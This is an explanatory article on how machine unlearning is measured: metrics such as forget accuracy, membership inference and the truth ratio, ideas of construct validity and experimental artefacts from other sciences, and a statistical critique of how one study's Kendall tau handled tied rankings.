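# When Machine Unlearning Metrics Disagree: Real Differences in Forgetting or Measurement Artefacts

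## What is machine unlearning, and what do its metrics measure?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. An algorithm changes the model's weights, and tests then check whether the influence is gone. The model may be an image classifier, a language model or a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures.

Privacy law supplied the first motive for machine unlearning. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand the erasure of their data. According to *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a company has 30 days to honour each request, so it may have to unlearn repeatedly from a model it has already altered. *MUSE* also cites a second motive, copyright suits such as *Tremblay v. OpenAI*. A third motive is safety, and *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used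 unlearning to reduce the malicious use of language models. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), a survey of the field, adds biased reasoning, toxic output and planted backdoors as reasons to unlearn.

The sure way to remove data from a model is to delete it and retrain from scratch. Lizzo and Heck call this prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters. An early alternative, SISA training (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), splits the data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each, so the developer only has to retrain the sub-models that used the deleted data. But the developer has to plan for this before training starts, and it needs a lot of storage. Most work on large models therefore uses *approximate* unlearning, a short update to the finished model that should leave it close to what retraining would have produced.

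The *forget set* is the training examples whose influence should be removed, and the *retain set* is those whose influence should be kept. Training on both sets gives the *original model*, which an unlearning method turns into the *unlearned model*. The *retrained reference* is a model trained by the same recipe on the retain set only. Experimenters usually have enough compute to train this reference because they build the test around fine-tuning, a short further round of training of a general pretrained model. They fine-tune one copy of the pretrained model on both sets and another on the retain set alone, without repeating the compute-intensive pretraining.

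### Three goals that share a name

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the strictest goal a formal statement. Training is partly random, so the same recipe yields a somewhat different model each time, and the definition has to compare distributions of models. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces have the same distribution as models retrained on the retain set. It is approximate, with tolerance τ, if

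Dist(unlearned models, retrained models) ≤ τ

where Dist may compare weights or behaviour. The definition fixes the baseline and leaves the choice of distance open. Two metrics can therefore both be reasonable choices of Dist and still put the same models in a different order.

A second goal is that nobody can extract the forgotten material from the model, whether by rewording the question, training the model a little further or reading its internal activations. The weakest goal is that the model stops giving the answer when asked in the usual way.

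In practice, a model can meet one of these goals and nearly fail another. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned the vision-language model LLaVA on multiple-choice questions from the MMBench benchmark. Their retrained reference, which had never trained on the 100 forget questions, still answered 81% of them correctly, presumably from general knowledge and from what the pictures show. That reference is a perfect result by the strict definition but close to a total failure by the weakest goal.

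A model can refuse to answer questions about the forget set and still be influenced by it. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained, without permission, on another model's worked solutions to mathematics problems. After "unlearning", it declines to answer those problems but keeps the general reasoning skill it got from them, which a model retrained without the data would lack. Conversely, if a fact in the forget set also appears in the retain set, a model retrained without the forget set will still contain the fact, and anyone can extract it, even though the forget set had no influence on that model.

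*Suppression* means that the model stops giving an answer in the tested form but can still give it in another. *Incomplete forgetting* means that the unlearned model keeps information about the forget set that a model never trained on that set would lack. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for the strict goal and to call the rest suppression, editing, refusal or obfuscation. They grant that non-disclosure is often all a deployer needs, and object only to papers that claim deletion but test only for non-disclosure. Their standard is limited because a retrained reference is one run of one training recipe, but it gives experimenters a target value for a metric.

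### Methods and benchmarks

*Gradient ascent* reverses training on the forget set, changing the weights at each step to raise the model's error on those examples. It has no built-in stopping point, and Lizzo and Heck describe it as unstable at scale and damaging to unrelated abilities. *Gradient difference* adds ordinary training on the retain set at the same time. *Random labels* trains the model on the forget questions paired with wrong answers. *SalUn*, in the version that Khan and colleagues used, combines random labels with training on the retain set and updates only the half of the trainable weights that most affect the error on the forget set. *Retain-only fine-tuning* trains the model further on the retain set alone and relies on this to make it forget the forget set.

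*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) adapts a technique in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) drops the better answer from each pair and uses the forget-set answer as the worse one. The loss compares the answer's current probability with its probability under the original model. The updates weaken as the answer becomes less likely, which slows the collapse that gradient ascent tends to cause. A later variant called SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model.

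Li and colleagues introduced *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), which changes a model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. RMU pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a random vector and keeps those for retain-set text close to the original model's.

Three benchmarks recur in the literature on unlearning in language models. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) contains 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, and a fine-tuned model must forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. In MUSE, a model must forget the Harry Potter books or a set of BBC news articles, and is tested on six properties, including verbatim recall, factual recall and privacy. WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, according to *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), which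 presents a shared software framework for unlearning methods and metrics.

TOFU and MUSE add the material to the model by fine-tuning, so a retrained reference exists. WMDP has no such reference because it starts from an off-the-shelf model that picked up hazardous knowledge somewhere in pretraining, and nobody can say what a retrained model would score. Researchers instead treat a fall in accuracy as success. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) is typical in reporting WMDP accuracy, where lower is better, alongside accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU, where higher is better. By Yoon and colleagues' argument, a fall in WMDP accuracy measures the suppression of a capability.

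### What each metric computes

**Forget accuracy and retain accuracy.** Forget accuracy is the plainest of the metrics:

FA = forget-set questions answered correctly ÷ forget-set questions asked

Khan and colleagues treat the option letter that the model scores highest as the next token (a word or piece of a word) as its answer. Multimodal studies usually treat lower forget accuracy as better. But if the goal is to match retraining, the right value is the reference model's own accuracy, so in the LLaVA case above 0.80 would be excellent and 0.20 would be bad. Forget accuracy also cannot distinguish a model that has lost a fact from one that would still give it if the question were worded differently, or from one too damaged to answer anything.

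Retain accuracy (RA) is the same fraction over retain-set questions, and higher is better. It does not measure forgetting, since the original model scores very well on it before any unlearning. It also tests only the knowledge covered by the retain set, so Maini and colleagues added questions about real authors and general world facts to detect damage to less closely related knowledge.

*Operating-point distance* combines the two and measures both from the reference:

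D = |FA(unlearned) − FA(reference)| + |RA(unlearned) − RA(reference)|

A lower D is better. In the same LLaVA experiment, the original model had a forget accuracy of 0.99 and a retain accuracy of 0.95, and the reference had 0.81 and 0.96. Leaving the original model unchanged therefore gives D = 0.18 + 0.01 = 0.19. A method that reduced forget accuracy to zero and matched the reference's retain accuracy would get D = 0.81, which is more than four times worse. D weights the forget and retain gaps equally, which is a choice, and it ignores the model's internals. Two models can also reach the same accuracy by getting different questions right.

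**Membership inference.** This metric tests whether an outsider can tell that an example was in the training data. Lee and colleagues give the case of a diagnostic model: if someone can show that a patient's record was in the training set, they may learn that the patient has the disease, even if the model never repeats a word of the record. An attacker, usually a small classifier or a threshold on the model's error, tries to separate forget-set examples from comparable examples that the model never saw. Khan and colleagues average the attacker's success rates on the two groups to get a balanced accuracy, BA, and report

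membership advantage = 2 × |BA − 0.5|

Zero means that the attacker does no better than a coin. The absolute value is there because an attacker who is reliably wrong has found a difference too: balanced accuracies of 0.6 and 0.4 both give 0.2. Unlearning can fail in both directions. If the model's error on the forget set stays too low, the examples still look familiar, and if the method pushes the error abnormally high, they stand out for that reason. Lee and colleagues therefore compare with the reference. They take the AUC, the probability that the attack scores a random forget example as more member-like than a random unseen one, and compute

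PrivLeak = (AUC(unlearned) − AUC(reference)) ÷ AUC(reference)

Here the best value is zero, and a large value of either sign indicates a leak. A good score on either version shows only that the one attack the experimenter ran did not work. Both versions also need unseen examples from the same source as the forget set. Otherwise the attacker may only be detecting a difference in topic or date.

**Output divergence and activation distance.** Both compare the unlearned model with the retrained reference directly, on forget-set inputs, and for both lower means closer. Output divergence averages the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two models' predicted distributions p and q:

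JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = ½(p + q)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. Measuring the divergence of each prediction from their midpoint m makes the result symmetric and finite, and it is zero only when the two predictions are identical.

Activation distance does the comparison inside the network. Khan and colleagues take the output of the second-to-last layer of the language model, average it over the tokens of the prompt to get a vector a(x), and compute

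AD = average over forget inputs x of ‖a_unlearned(x) − a_reference(x)‖

that is, the ordinary straight-line distance between the two vectors. A result holds for the layer that the experimenter chose, and a small distance does not prove that the information is gone. The name is also slippery: Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, list "activation distance" among the metrics that compare output scores, so two papers may report different quantities under one label.

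Jeon and colleagues also showed that a model can score well on output-level metrics while keeping every internal feature of the class it was meant to forget. They froze all but the last layer of an image classifier, then trained that layer for 6.2 seconds to copy the original model's outputs with one class removed. Compared with five published unlearning methods, this method came closest to the retrained reference on membership inference and second closest on output divergence.

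**Answer probability.** For a question q and a correct answer a of |a| tokens, Maini and colleagues compute

P(a | q)^(1/|a|)

The exponent stops long answers from scoring low just for being long. A four-token answer with a total probability of 0.0016 scores 0.2, the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Papers that leave out the reference treat a lower value on the forget set as more forgetting. The metric's weakness is that it depends on exact wording. Fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence in the training data, so a fall may show only that the model has lost that sentence. Maini and colleagues use the same name for a different formula on their multiple-choice questions about real authors and world facts, where they divide the correct answer's probability by the sum over all the options.

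**Text overlap.** ROUGE-L compares what the model writes with the correct answer by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. The recall version, which TOFU uses, is

ROUGE-L recall = length of that shared sequence ÷ length of the correct answer

MUSE measures verbatim recall with the F1 version, which also penalises extra words. The experimenter gives the model the opening of a passage from the forget set and scores its continuation against the real one. A lower score on the forget set usually counts as success. Suppose the correct answer is "The author was born in Lisbon" and the model writes "The author was born in Oslo". Five of the six words match, so recall is 0.83 even though the birthplace is wrong. Dorna and colleagues warn that TOFU's long, descriptive answers make this template matching worse. A refusal scores near zero, well below a retrained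 reference model that guesses in the right style.

**The truth ratio.** Maini and colleagues designed this metric to get round the problem of wording. They had GPT-4 write a paraphrase of each correct answer, and five answers that keep its general form but are false. The ratio is

R = average over wrong answers w of P(w | q)^(1/|w|) ÷ P(paraphrase | q)^(1/|paraphrase|)

A model that still has the fact assigns the false answers much lower probability than the true one, so R is small, and it rises as the preference for the truth disappears. The target is the retrained reference's distribution of R, rather than either end of the scale. TOFU computes R for every forget question on both models and applies a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The p-value is TOFU's *forget quality*, and a high one means that the test found no difference.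 The smallest forget set has only 40 questions, so the test could easily miss a modest difference. R also discards the absolute probabilities, so a model that gives every answer almost no probability can have the same R as one that simply lacks the fact.

Dorna and colleagues changed the formula to suit their own purpose:

truth ratio = P(paraphrase) ÷ (P(paraphrase) + P(wrong answer))

This version rises with the model's knowledge. If the paraphrase has a probability of 0.4 and the wrong answer 0.1, TOFU's formula gives 0.25 and this version gives 0.8.

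### Comparing two rankings

To measure how far two metrics disagree, researchers rank the same methods by each metric and compute a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order). In an invented example with four methods, the order by forget accuracy, from first to last, is random labels, gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, while the order by activation distance is gradient ascent, random labels, RMU and NPO. To compute Kendall's tau, one such correlation, researchers compare every pair of methods. A pair is concordant if both metrics rank the same method higher, and discordant if they don't.

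| Pair | Ahead by forget accuracy | Ahead by activation distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels, gradient ascent | Random labels | Gradient ascent | Discordant |
| Random labels, NPO | Random labels | Random labels | Concordant |
| Random labels, RMU | Random labels | Random labels | Concordant |
| Gradient ascent, NPO | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent | Concordant |
| Gradient ascent, RMU | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent | Concordant |
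| NPO, RMU | NPO | RMU | Discordant |

With four concordant and two discordant pairs,

τ = (4 − 2) ÷ 6 = 0.33

Khan and colleagues use tau-b, a version of tau that corrects for ties. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks instead of scores. For the same two rankings, rho is 0.6, so a tau from one paper can't be compared directly with a rho from another.

Both coefficients also require each metric to rank models from most to least forgotten. For a single question with one wrong answer, Dorna and colleagues' truth ratio equals 1 ÷ (1 + R), where R is the other truth ratio, so it falls whenever R rises. Ranking models from highest to lowest by each ratio therefore gives a tau of exactly −1, although both formulas use the same two probabilities.

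## What makes a disagreement between metrics an artefact?

Reversing one of the two truth-ratio rankings removes their disagreement without changing any model. Most disagreements are harder to diagnose because different causes can produce the same conflicting rankings.

### Four explanations

Two metrics may disagree because they measure different things. Suppose an unlearned model has the same forget accuracy as the retrained reference, but its activations on the forget questions are still far from the reference's. Forget accuracy depends only on the model's final choices, while activation distance depends on its internal state, so a method can rank first on one and last on the other without an error in either.

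Two metrics can also measure the same thing with different sensitivity. Forget accuracy and answer probability both measure how strongly a model still prefers the trained answer, but accuracy changes only when another option overtakes it. Suppose there are 100 forget questions with four options each. Model X gives the trained answer a probability of 0.45 on every question, which is still the highest of the four. Model Y gives it 0.90 on 95 questions and 0.20 on the other five, where it chooses a different option. Y has forgotten more by accuracy (0.95 against 1.00), but X has forgotten far more by average probability (0.45 against 0.87).

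A disagreement between metrics is an artefact when the measuring procedure produces it. Suppose a scorer takes the first capital letter from A to D in the reply as the model's answer. It will read "Based on the picture, the answer is C" as B. If an unlearning method makes the model start its replies this way, forget accuracy falls even though the model has lost no facts. Activation distance doesn't use the scorer, so it doesn't show this false improvement.

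Finally, metrics can disagree by chance. Suppose two methods both have a true forget accuracy of 0.80. If each is tested on 100 questions, its measured score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04, and if the errors are independent, the gap between the scores has a standard error of about 0.057. A five-point lead for either method is therefore weak evidence that the methods differ. A second metric with its own independent noise would rank two equally good methods in the opposite order half the time.

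When metrics disagree because they have different targets or sensitivities, the disagreement reflects facts about the models. It would remain even if the experimenter fixed every bug, asked unlimited questions and trained many copies of each model. Disagreement caused by a bug in the scorer would disappear once the bug was fixed, and disagreement caused by chance would shrink as questions and copies were added. An unlucky training run can produce a model that really did forget less. That difference is real for the one model, but it is an artefact in a ranking of methods, because the ranking is a claim about what each method usually does.

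A real difference between the unlearned model and the reference model does not always mean that forgetting was incomplete. An unlearning update can damage the network and so move its activations away from the reference model's, even when no trace of the forget set remains.

A disagreement between metrics can have several causes at once, so finding one fault in a procedure is no reason to dismiss the whole disagreement. Suppose method A's forget accuracy is 20 points below method B's, but B does better on answer probability. Fixing the scorer shrinks the accuracy gap to 12 points, and averaging over five training runs shrinks it to 8. The scorer and chance explain 12 of the 20 points, but B still does better on answer probability. The remaining disagreement could come from a difference in sensitivity between the two metrics.

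### The definition of an artefact

Researchers in every experimental field worry about artefacts, but the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen and the philosopher Carl Craver found no standard definition in the philosophy of science. They proposed one in "Experimental Artefacts" (2021), which *Distinguishing scientific results from experimental artifacts* (Moore, 2022) summarises. Dan-Cohen had watched two synthetic biologists spend months trying to convince reviewers that their main result was real.

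The definition has a causal part and a pragmatic part. An instrument should provide a causal chain from the thing under study to the reading, and an artefact arises when some other process disrupts that chain. In the scorer example, the chain should run from what the model has learned, through the option it chooses, to the score, but the capital letter of "Based" disrupted it.

The account is pragmatic because the researcher's interest determines which causal chain is the right one. Moore gives the example of sonograms, in which kidney stones produce sparkles. An anatomist treats the sparkles as artefacts because nothing in the kidney looks like that, while a doctor uses them to find the stones.

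A model trained on multiple-choice questions with the options in a fixed order may learn that the answer to a certain question is B without learning the fact behind it. If the goal of unlearning is that the model can no longer disclose the fact, a correct "B" counts as an artefact. If the goal is a model that matches one that never saw the data, the memorised letter is an influence that unlearning should have removed. Researchers therefore have to say which goal they are testing before they call a disagreement between metrics an artefact.

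In unlearning metrics, an artefact is a feature of a result that researchers attribute to the model but that comes from the measuring procedure. Chance can mislead them in the same way, but fresh questions and further training runs reduce its effect, whereas rerunning a faulty scorer gives the same wrong answer with smaller error bars. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that even replicable results are uninformative without valid measures.

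### Construct validity

Forgetting, like anxiety or intelligence, cannot be observed directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such a postulated attribute a *construct*. Researchers can validate a test by correlating its scores with an outside measure, or criterion, if they accept that criterion as fully adequate. Otherwise, they have to investigate the test's *construct validity*, which means asking what attribute accounts for the scores.

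The retrained reference is the closest thing unlearning has to a criterion, but Khan and colleagues say it is "not a gold-standard oracle", partly because retraining with a different recipe could produce an equally valid reference. So even experiments with a reference need some investigation of construct validity.

Cronbach and Meehl warn that when two tests supposed to measure the same construct fail to correlate as they should, that failure alone cannot show whether the fault lies in one test, the other, or the idea of the construct. A low tau between forget accuracy and activation distance is ambiguous in the same way.

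They noted one exception: two valid tests can fail to correlate if some other attribute raises the score on one and lowers it on the other. In unlearning, damage to the model can do this. It reduces forget accuracy, which many papers count as success, and tends to increase the distance from the reference's activations, which counts as failure. Experimenters can test this explanation because retain accuracy provides a separate measure of damage. If damage is the cause, the two metrics should agree better among models with similar retain accuracy.

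More evidence can narrow the possibilities in the same way. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Correlations with a second anxiety scale and with friends' ratings of tenseness would support anxiety, and negligible correlations with social class and career aims would count against ambition. No single correlation is enough, so the case rests on all of them together. Schimmack complains that few psychologists have followed this advice and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore still unknown.

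### A matrix for unlearning

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned this reasoning into an experimental design. They argued that every test is a "trait-method unit", so its scores reflect both the property it is meant to measure and the method it uses. In data that Kelley and Krey collected from schoolchildren in the 1930s, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The scores depended more on the method than on the trait. Researchers need at least two traits and two methods to detect this.

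A small version for unlearning could test two properties, knowledge of the forget set and knowledge of the retain set, each with both multiple-choice and free-text questions. The experimenter gives all four tests to, say, 40 unlearned models and correlates the scores across the models. The numbers here are invented, and a higher score means the model knows more.

| | Forget, multiple choice | Retain, multiple choice | Forget, free text | Retain, free text |
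|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Retain, multiple choice | 0.35 | (0.90) | | |
| Forget, free text | 0.65 | 0.15 | (0.85) | |
| Retain, free text | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.30 | (0.85) |

Tests of the same property in different formats should agree, and in these invented results their values are 0.65 for the forget set and 0.60 for the retain set. Both exceed the two values of 0.15, where the tests share neither property nor format, as Campbell and Fiske would require. Both also exceed 0.35 and 0.30, as they should, since those tests share only a format.

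The results would fail if the two multiple-choice tests correlated at 0.75 with each other while the two forget-set tests correlated at only 0.20. An update could cause this by disturbing the model's preferences among the option letters, which would lower every multiple-choice score regardless of the question's topic. A researcher who compared only the two forget-set tests might conclude that the model was hiding knowledge, but the other cells would show the influence of the format.

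The values in brackets are reliabilities, the correlation of each test with a repetition of itself on fresh questions. They limit what the other cells can show. If random errors are independent, the highest correlation that two tests can be expected to reach is

√(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

If the two forget-set tests measured exactly the same property, their reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.85 would limit their expected correlation to √(0.90 × 0.85) = 0.87. If both reliabilities were 0.40, the limit would be 0.40, and chance alone would explain the shortfall. Campbell and Fiske add that too little variation in a sample also lowers correlations. In an experiment where every method forgets about equally well, even good metrics will rank the methods in nearly random order.

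Campbell and Fiske advise including properties that researchers expect to be independent, but very strong updates cause *collapse*, in which unlearning also destroys performance on the retain set. Collapsed models score low on all four tests, and a few of them can raise every correlation in the matrix. An experimenter should therefore compute the matrix both with and without them.

Campbell and Fiske suggest that when two formats disagree, either neither measures the property, only one does, or the property isn't a single thing. If forgetting is several properties, the metrics measure different things, and the remedy is to report them separately. Psychologists later developed statistical models to separate the effects of traits from those of methods. According to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, these models often fail to converge, and researchers disagree about how to specify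 them. With so few unlearning methods, comparing the cells directly is probably safer.

### The experimenter's regress

All of this assumes that researchers can recognise a trustworthy test. The sociologist Harry Collins doubted that they could. Scientists need a good instrument to get a correct result, but they can only tell that an instrument is good by whether its results are correct. Collins called this problem the *experimenter's regress*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), he held that no formal criterion can break the circle, and that scientists instead reach agreement by negotiation, in which careers and social interests play a part.

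With a retrained reference, researchers can check whether a metric distinguishes a model that trained on the forget set from one that did not before they apply it to other models. But Khan and colleagues point out that no retrained model exists for knowledge that a model picked up in pretraining. Suppose an unlearned model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions drops to chance, but a small classifier that reads its activations can still pick out the right answers. One researcher might conclude that the model has hidden knowledge, and another that the classifier learned the answers from its own training examples. To decide which test is right, they would need to know whether the knowledge is still there, which is what the tests are meant to determine.

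Collins's main example was the physicist Joseph Weber, who claimed to have detected gravitational waves when six other experiments had found none. Collins argued that method alone could not decide between the results, since nobody yet knew what a working detector should find. The philosopher Allan Franklin, who co-wrote the encyclopedia's article, replies that the physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claim. Weber's critics put pulses of known energy into their detectors and recovered them, while his analysis procedure missed such pulses. They also ran his preferred procedure on their own data and still found no waves. Weber had admitted a programming error that generated false coincidences between his two detectors, and he had reported coincidences in data recorded four hours apart.

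*Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) describes Franklin's view that calibration lets physicists validate a result independently of its interpretation. Collins objects that an artificial pulse is a surrogate, and that success with it gives no independent reason to trust the detector. Franklin says in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the gravitational-wave case is not at all typical of physics experiments.

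In unlearning, the equivalent of a known pulse is an invented fact that the experimenter adds by fine-tuning. A sound metric should detect the fact in a model that was trained on it and not in one that wasn't. This answers Collins well when the forget set is itself fine-tuned material. His objection is stronger for pretraining knowledge, because a model may store a fact from one short round of fine-tuning differently from one that appeared thousands of times in its pretraining data. Passing the calibration is still informative, since a metric that misses even the planted fact can't be trusted to detect anything subtler.

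Calibration is only one of the strategies that Franklin lists, and several others carry over to unlearning:

- **Reproduce a known artefact.** Chemists who had to put a sample in an oil paste or in solution checked that the spectrum of the oil or the solvent appeared in their readings. Khan and colleagues did something similar when they put realistic coding errors into their training code to measure the effects.
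- **Eliminate other explanations.** Scientists who reported electric discharges in Saturn's rings first ruled out faulty telemetry, lightning and dust. An unlearning researcher would rule out the scorer and damage to the model.
- **Confirm by independent means.** Biologists trust a pattern in a cell more when different kinds of microscope show it, since these are unlikely to share the same errors. Two metrics that depend on one scorer lack this independence.
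- **Allow for the number of comparisons.** Particle physicists raised their threshold for a new particle from three standard deviations to four, because they plotted so many graphs each year that chance would produce some three-deviation bumps. Five metrics form 10 pairs and six unlearning methods form 15, which gives 150 chances of a reversal. If no real differences existed, a 5% significance test would still flag seven or eight.

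Franklin regards these as strategies, not rules, and none of them guarantees a correct result. Cronbach and Meehl give a more hopeful example, the thermometer. People first trusted mercury because it roughly agreed with their sense of heat. It then proved more consistent than that sense, gave steadier melting points and fitted a theory of moving molecules, so it replaced the sense of heat as the standard. People could come to trust a new unlearning metric in the same way, at first because it roughly agrees with forget accuracy.

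### How strong is the evidence? A worked example

A researcher can learn from a procedure without being sure that it works. Thebault and Okasha (2026), in *Confirmation and Artefact Asymmetry*, discuss Galileo, who knew rather little about how his telescope worked. They argue that such observations can be evidence under certain conditions, which concern the probability that an observation is an artefact if the apparatus is not working properly. A bad telescope might well produce spots of light, but it is unlikely to produce spots that move like the moons of a planet.

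The same reasoning applies to unlearning. Suppose that an unlearned model matches the retrained reference on multiple-choice questions, but gives more of the forgotten answers than the reference does on free-text questions. All the probabilities that follow are invented. The chance that the free-text procedure is faulty is 0.4. If the procedure is sound, the disagreement appears with probability 0.8 when forgetting is incomplete and 0.05 when it is complete. If the procedure is faulty, the disagreement appears with probability 0.7 either way. Then

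P(disagreement | incomplete) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.76

P(disagreement | complete) = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.31

The *likelihood ratio* is 0.76 ÷ 0.31, so the disagreement is about 2.5 times as probable if forgetting is incomplete. A researcher who began at even odds should put the probability of incomplete forgetting at 0.71. This evidence is fairly weak because a faulty procedure would usually have produced the disagreement anyway.

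If a faulty procedure would produce this disagreement with a probability of only 0.05, and the chance of a fault is still 0.4, the two probabilities become 0.50 and 0.05. The likelihood ratio rises to 10, and even odds become a probability of 0.91.

Researchers can't choose how their faults behave, but they can run a control. A good one here is to apply the same unlearning method to the retrained reference, which had no forget-set information to lose, and repeat both tests on it. If the disagreement appears again, incomplete forgetting cannot be the reason. Under the original assumptions, a control with no disagreement reduces the probability of a fault from 0.4 to

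(0.4 × 0.3) ÷ (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.95) = 0.17

and almost doubles the likelihood ratio. A control that does show the disagreement raises the probability of a fault to 0.90 and makes the original finding nearly worthless.

| Case | P(disagreement given incomplete forgetting) | P(disagreement given complete forgetting) | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.76 | 0.31 | 2.5 | 0.71 |
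| Control shows no disagreement | 0.78 | 0.16 | 4.8 | 0.83 |
| Control shows the same disagreement | 0.71 | 0.64 | 1.1 | 0.53 |

These figures assume that a fault affects the two models independently. If a fault always affects both models alike, a clean control rules out every fault that could have produced the disagreement, and the ratio rises to 16. The control must also be susceptible to the same faults as the unlearned model. An ordinary retrained model would not reveal the "Based on the picture" problem, because only unlearning makes a model reply that way. Even the better control is imperfect, since gradient ascent and NPO expose the model to the forget-set answers while making them less likely.

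The starting probabilities matter too. With plenty of data, researchers who start from different probabilities tend to agree eventually, but Linnemann and Wüthrich (2026) point out in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that this often doesn't happen in frontier research. After the clean control in the table, a researcher who started at 0.5 reaches 0.83, while one who started at 0.1 reaches only 0.35.

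## What does disagreement between datasets show?

When two metrics conflict on one dataset, researchers can repeat the comparison on others. The conflict may come from something odd about the questions in that dataset, but if it recurs across several datasets, the metrics or the unlearning methods are a more likely cause.

The check only works if each dataset can distinguish between the methods. It also assumes that the datasets don't share a fault, such as the same bad scorer. A method can rank first on one dataset and last on another. This may be due to chance, but it may also reflect a real difference in how well the method removes different kinds of material.

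### The first version of the Khan study

In a study first posted in May 2026, Khan and colleagues made 36 unlearned copies of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They applied four unlearning methods to three datasets (MLLMU-Bench, UnLOK-VQA and MMUBench), using three random seeds for each combination. They ranked the methods by forget accuracy, retain accuracy, membership advantage, activation distance and output divergence.

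The study reported a tau for each of the ten pairs of metrics. The tau between forget accuracy and activation distance was −0.26, so methods that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. Khan and colleagues claimed that this conflict was structural and not noise, although they also listed sensitivity to noise as a limitation, with only 36 models in the study. To address the conflict, they proposed a composite score called UQS, which weighted the metrics by their correlations with a retrained model.

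The forget accuracies behind the −0.26 hardly vary:

| Dataset | Forget accuracy of the four methods |
|---|---|
| UnLOK-VQA | 1.000 for all four |
| MLLMU-Bench | 0.000 for all four |
| MMUBench (seed 42) | 26 or 25 of 30 questions |
| Average over the three datasets | 0.622 for three methods, 0.611 for the fourth |

Every unlearned model answered all the forget questions correctly on UnLOK-VQA and none correctly on MLLMU-Bench. A faulty scorer could produce such values, as could material that the model never learned. Whatever the cause, forget accuracy on these two datasets cannot show which method forgot more.

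On the remaining dataset, MMUBench, 26 correct answers out of 30 give a three-dataset average of (1 + 0 + 26/30) ÷ 3 = 0.622, and 25 give 0.611. The gap of 0.011 between the fourth method and the other three therefore comes from a single MMUBench question. Those three tie exactly, but the study still gives them different ranks.

The formula for tau-b is

τ_b = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) ÷ √(pairs untied on one metric × pairs untied on the other)

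If all four methods tie on forget accuracy, every pair is tied and the correlation formula becomes 0 ÷ 0. The correlation between forget accuracy and activation distance is therefore undefined on UnLOK-VQA and MLLMU-Bench.

The reported numbers suggest that the analysis ranked the tied methods anyway. Without ties, the tau between two rankings of four methods is always a multiple of 1/3. An average of nine such taus, one for each dataset and seed, is therefore a multiple of 1/27, and all ten values in the first version are multiples of 1/27 within rounding. For example, −7/27 rounds to the reported −0.26, so the nine taus behind it would add up to −7/3.

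In reply to doubts about the other datasets, Khan and colleagues said that the conflict persists on MMUBench alone, with a tau of −0.22, or −2/9. The three MMUBench taus would then add up to −2/3. The remaining −5/3, about 71% of the total, would come from the two datasets on which every method had the same forget accuracy.

Arbitrary tie-breaking, such as ranking tied methods by their order in a file, can easily produce a negative tau. Gradient ascent came last by activation distance (seed 42) on both UnLOK-VQA and MLLMU-Bench. If the arbitrary order put gradient ascent first, all three of its pairs would be discordant, and tau would be at most zero even if the other three pairs agreed.

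The one difference in forget accuracy that does exist points the other way. The method with the lowest average forget accuracy also has the lowest average activation distance, so the two metrics agree about it. Counting its three pairs as concordant and the other three as tied on forget accuracy, and assuming no ties in activation distance, gives

τ_b = (3 − 0) ÷ √(3 × 6) = 0.71

This result doesn't show that the metrics agree, since one different answer could have changed it. But the data can't show that they disagree either, because a defensible treatment of ties changes the value from −0.26 to +0.71.

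### How much tau varies by chance

Suppose that forget accuracy had ranked the four methods without ties. Four methods can stand in 24 orders. If the second metric had nothing to do with the first, each order would be equally likely, and tau would have this distribution:

| Tau | −1 | −0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders out of 24 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

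The mean is zero. The standard deviation for n items without ties is

√(2(2n + 5) ÷ (9n(n − 1)))

which is 0.49 for n = 4. Nine of the 24 orders give a tau of −0.33 or lower, so a single comparison of four methods would show at least that much conflict 38% of the time even if the metrics were unrelated.

Averaging reduces chance variation if the comparisons are independent. The average of three independent taus has a standard deviation of 0.49 ÷ √3 = 0.28, so the MMUBench figure of −0.22 is less than one standard deviation from zero. The average of nine has a standard deviation of 0.16, so −0.26 is about 1.6 standard deviations below zero. Chance would produce a value at least that far from zero roughly one time in nine.

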